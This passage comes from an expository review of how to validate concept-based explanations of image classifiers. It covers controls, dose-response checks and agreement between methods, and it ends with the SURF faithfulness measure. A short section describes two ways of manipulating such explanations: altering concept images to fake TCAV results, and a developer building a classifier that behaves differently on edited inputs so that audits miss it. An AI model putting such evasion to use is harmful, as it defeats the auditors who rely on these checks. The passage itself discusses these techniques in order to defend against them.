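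Goyal and colleagues state that passing both checks does not prove an estimate correct, while failing suggests that it is badly wrong. They ran the checks on coloured digits, where both of their estimators were accurate. They report no checks for the pasted objects. There, the estimator that edited real images measured only about half of the true effect in three of the four classifiers, and it is unknown whether the checks would have detected this error.

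The dummy concept is also too weak a control for confounding. A confounded concept appears to affect the decision because it occurs alongside something that does, but the dummy concept was unrelated to the digit and to everything else in the picture. A stricter negative control is an irrelevant concept that is strongly correlated with a relevant one.

Rane and colleagues ran such a control with skin photographs. They took a network that had learned to use an artificial microscope lens as a sign of melanoma and tested it on images in which a timestamp, which it had never seen in training, often appeared with the lens. The correlation between lens and timestamp rose from 0.32 to 0.95 across the test sets. ICON assigned the timestamp less than 1% of the importance in every set. A linear probe assigned it more as the correlation rose, and the figure from ordinary concept vectors jumped between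 0.5% and 11% from one set to the next. The methods other than ICON would have passed more easily if the timestamp had not been correlated with the lens.

Even here, the true effect may not be exactly zero. In a paste test, the analyst can create a case where it is by making two control patches for each image and tossing a coin to decide which one to call "the concept". Averaged over many images, the difference between their effects should be close to zero, and its spread shows how large a difference the patches alone can produce.

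As a positive control in a paste test, the analyst can insert something the classifier is known to detect. Suppose a retinal classifier reliably detects large haemorrhages in ordinary photographs but hardly responds to a pasted one. The pasting procedure is then suspect, so a weak response to a pasted cotton-wool spot would not show that the classifier does not use cotton-wool spots.

### Random inserts, doses and repetition

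Random inserts show whether the concept has more effect than arbitrary content would. An analyst could paste in 99 unrelated scraps of retina, prepared like the spot, and compare each one's average effect with the spot's. If four of the 99 have an effect at least as large, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The spot is then unusual among inserts, though the estimated size of its effect could still be wrong. The result also depends on the choice of scraps. Rosenzweig and colleagues found that ordinary squares of street changed more labels than shuffled pixels did.

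In a dose-response check, the analyst varies the amount of the concept, and the measured effect should change with it. The dose can be the number of spots in a picture or the contrast of a calcium deposit. A steady rise makes a chance result unlikely, but the classifier may still be responding to the edit itself, because pasting in more spots also adds more pasted edges. The control patches therefore have to increase along with the dose.

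The dose can also be the strength of a shortcut in the training data, as in the lens experiments of Rane and colleagues. A correct measure of reliance should rise when the lens becomes more common in the training images, and stay flat when it becomes more common only in the test images. ICON passed both checks, but the linear probe failed the second, so a rising curve from a probe may reflect the test images rather than the network.

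Repeating the test with different places and inserts shows how far a result generalises. Suppose five cotton-wool spots from different patients have average effects of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.6, but none of the spots has an effect near that value. The classifier may respond to one type of spot and not to another, which an analyst using a single insert would have missed. The standard error across the five spots is 0.19, and with so few spots the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.1. To narrow it, the analyst would need to add more spots, because adding more retinas would make little difference.

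Known-answer tests also need to be repeated, because two networks trained on the same data can learn different things. Dembinsky and colleagues trained at least five networks for each setting and reported the median.

### Agreement between methods

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. A pasted spot may have a visible edge, while two photographs of the same skin, with and without ink, may differ in lighting. It would be a coincidence if these flaws shifted both results in the same direction by the same amount. Agreement between two image generators trained on the same confounded photographs is weaker evidence, because both could easily make the same mistake.

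Retraining can provide a different kind of check, as it did for Rane and colleagues' binge-drinking network. The fall in accuracy on balanced data confirmed that sex was a major cue, but it couldn't confirm the percentage ICON had assigned to sex.

Disagreement needs interpretation, since methods may measure different things. Hiding and pasting can correctly give different effects because they start from different images. The results of Pahde and colleagues contain a more worrying disagreement. They tried several ways to make a ResNet-50 stop using the planted artefacts. One of these removes the artefact's concept vector from the activations, but only for images that seem to contain the artefact. They then measured the accuracy on images without the artefact and on images of all classes with it inserted, as well as the distance of the TCAV score from its neutral value of 0.5:

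| Planted artefact | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | TCAV's distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle on skin photographs | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Timestamp on digestive-tract images | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Brightness of chest X-rays | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

The circle still lowered the network's accuracy by 27 points, the most of the three artefacts, yet it had the lowest TCAV value. Anyone who checked only TCAV would have concluded that the correction had worked best on the circle.

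Several things could explain this. TCAV does not measure the size of the influence, and the three collections have different classes. The correction and TCAV both depend on a concept vector, so a poor vector could leave the shortcut in place and keep TCAV from detecting it. The circle may also lower accuracy by covering part of the picture. Adding it to the test images of a network trained without it would show how much of the 27 points comes from this covering.

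### Results that look right

Many papers support a method by showing that its results make sense to a specialist, as Hassanpour and colleagues did for the Augmented Concept Activation Vector. A specialist knows which lesions ought to matter, so their judgement tests whether the results are plausible, not whether this network uses those lesions.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that a network's saliency maps can become much more plausible while its behaviour improves little. They studied explanation-guided learning, in which developers mark the relevant part of each training picture and use the marks to steer the network. Some versions penalise the network when its saliency map highlights pixels outside the marked object. These raised the share of importance inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched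 the garment. Another version, which added training pictures showing only the object, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility. An expert shown the saliency maps would probably have preferred the networks whose behaviour had improved less.

Viewers' confidence in their reading of a saliency map is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from the caption experiment and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

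Specialists are more useful when they disagree with a result and someone investigates why. In a network that grades retinopathy, Kim and colleagues found a high TCAV score for a type of aneurysm at grade 1, although doctors associate it with grade 2. The network also tended to label grade 1 photographs as grade 2, which is consistent with the score. Confounding could have produced the same score, so the next step would be to add or remove the aneurysms in the photographs and see whether the network's grade changes.

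The accuracy of the linear classifier behind a concept vector is also weak evidence that the vector captures the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that such classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept. To show this, the researchers compared ordinary concept vectors with ones deliberately trained to detect the accompanying features.

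Reference values can also favour a method when both are produced in the same way. *Hide and Seek* hides concepts, and its researchers compared it with a ranking they had also made by hiding concepts. Dembinsky and colleagues' test of saliency maps has a similar overlap. The test replaces pixels with the average colour in order of importance and records when the network's answer changes. Three of the six methods they tested also replace regions with that colour. In the ResNet-18, these three often had high scores from the start, which may be partly because they use the same replacement as the test.

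### From planted shortcuts to natural concepts

All the tests with known answers use concepts that researchers have added, and a method may do better or worse on a naturally occurring concept, such as a lesion. Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM doesn't guarantee success on natural images. They argue that BAM is the easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones.

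There is a good case for testing methods on planted features. A pasted dog has a clear outline, a known position and no natural link to the scene. If a method reports that the dog affects a classifier's decision when it doesn't, it can hardly be trusted to measure the effects of bleeding and cotton-wool spots, which occur together in the same patients. Some planted shortcuts also closely resemble real ones. Scanners print timestamps on images, and the coloured squares look like marks found in skin photographs.

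Planted shortcuts tend to be uniform and easy to separate from the object, which affects the results. Dembinsky and colleagues found that training on the object alone worked well against coloured squares and strongly matched backgrounds, but only weakly and inconsistently against colour casts, which also cover the object. Pahde and colleagues looked for shortcuts by grouping saliency maps that highlighted similar places. This method picked out the microscope circle, which is always in much the same place, but scattered the photographs with rulers across the groups. Testing it only on circles would have wrongly suggested that it could find rulers too.

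However, some of the strongest planted shortcuts in the same study, including the timestamp, were hard to find by looking for unusual activity in the network, because a cue that dominates the decisions no longer looks unusual.

A known-answer test should use a planted concept that resembles the natural one in size, position, contrast and overlap with the rest of the picture. For cotton-wool spots, faint pale patches near the blood vessels would be better than a coloured square in the corner. Failing such a test is a strong reason to reject a method for measuring the natural concept, while passing it is moderate evidence in the method's favour.

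Researchers have to train a network to plant a shortcut in it, so this test checks the method on a different network from the one a hospital has bought. Checking the method on the hospital's own classifier still requires positive and negative controls and, where possible, photographs of the same object before and after a physical change.

### Manipulated examples

The checks so far assume that everyone involved is honest. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023), Brown and Kvinge showed that someone could change a TCAV result without touching the classifier, by subtly altering the images that define a concept. These alterations made corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs, and made stripes appear unimportant for recognising zebras. Alterations designed for one network often worked on others.

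Brown and Kvinge took the usual precaution of repeating TCAV with fresh random comparison images, but the false result persisted across 70 different sets because the altered concept images stayed the same. Ordinary random noise in the concept images also changed the scores, so a result may be unreliable even if nobody has tampered with the images. An analyst can guard against both problems by checking that the result holds with a second set of concept images from an independent source.

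Paste tests don't need a collection of concept images, but a dishonest analyst could still choose an insert or position that gives the desired answer. Publishing the inserts and the rule for placing them makes this easier to detect. A dishonest developer could also build a classifier that behaves differently on edited images. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja) cites earlier work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on an undesirable feature by changing its behaviour only on unnatural inputs. Realistic edits and real photographs are harder for such a classifier to distinguish from ordinary inputs.

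### Measuring faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja's own subject, in 2026, is whether concept explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computes. They study methods that discover concepts automatically and give each one a weight for each class. If the explanation is complete, a person should be able to combine the concepts and weights and get the network's output. Their measure, SURF, does this with a simple sum:

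$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P_k(h)$$

Here $P_k(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the activations $h$ of the last hidden layer, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the weight of that concept for class $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the reconstructed logit. SURF compares the reconstructed logits and probabilities with the real ones for every class.

To test SURF against two older measures, they made three explanations whose order they knew. One was exact, because it used the network's own final weights. Another had the right concept vectors but random importance weights, and the last was entirely random. The table gives the error in the probabilities, from 0 for a perfect match to 1:

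| Measure | Exact | Random importance weights | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ICE method | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| From ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The ICE measure did not detect the random importance weights because it does not use importance weights. The version of the ConceptSHAP measure shown here rated the entirely random explanation best, probably because it trains an additional network that can compensate for a bad explanation. SURF ranked all three explanations correctly. Its error of zero for the exact explanation was guaranteed because its sum has the same form as the network's last layer, but the other two results were not guaranteed.

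Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven explanation methods. On a network that recognises objects, the best had a probability error of 0.195. ICE's explanations gave the same top class as the network for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628. An explanation can therefore match the network's top class for nearly every image and still misrepresent how the network scores the other classes.

SURF applies only to the last layer, and a low error does not show that the concepts are named correctly. The exact explanation has no error, but it consists of the network's own weights, and a doctor can't tell from them whether they respond to spots or to bleeding. If someone labelled a direction "cotton-wool spots" when it actually followed bleeding, the error would stay the same, because the error is calculated without the label. To test the label, the analyst has to add spots to a retina without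 bleeding and see whether the activations move in that direction.
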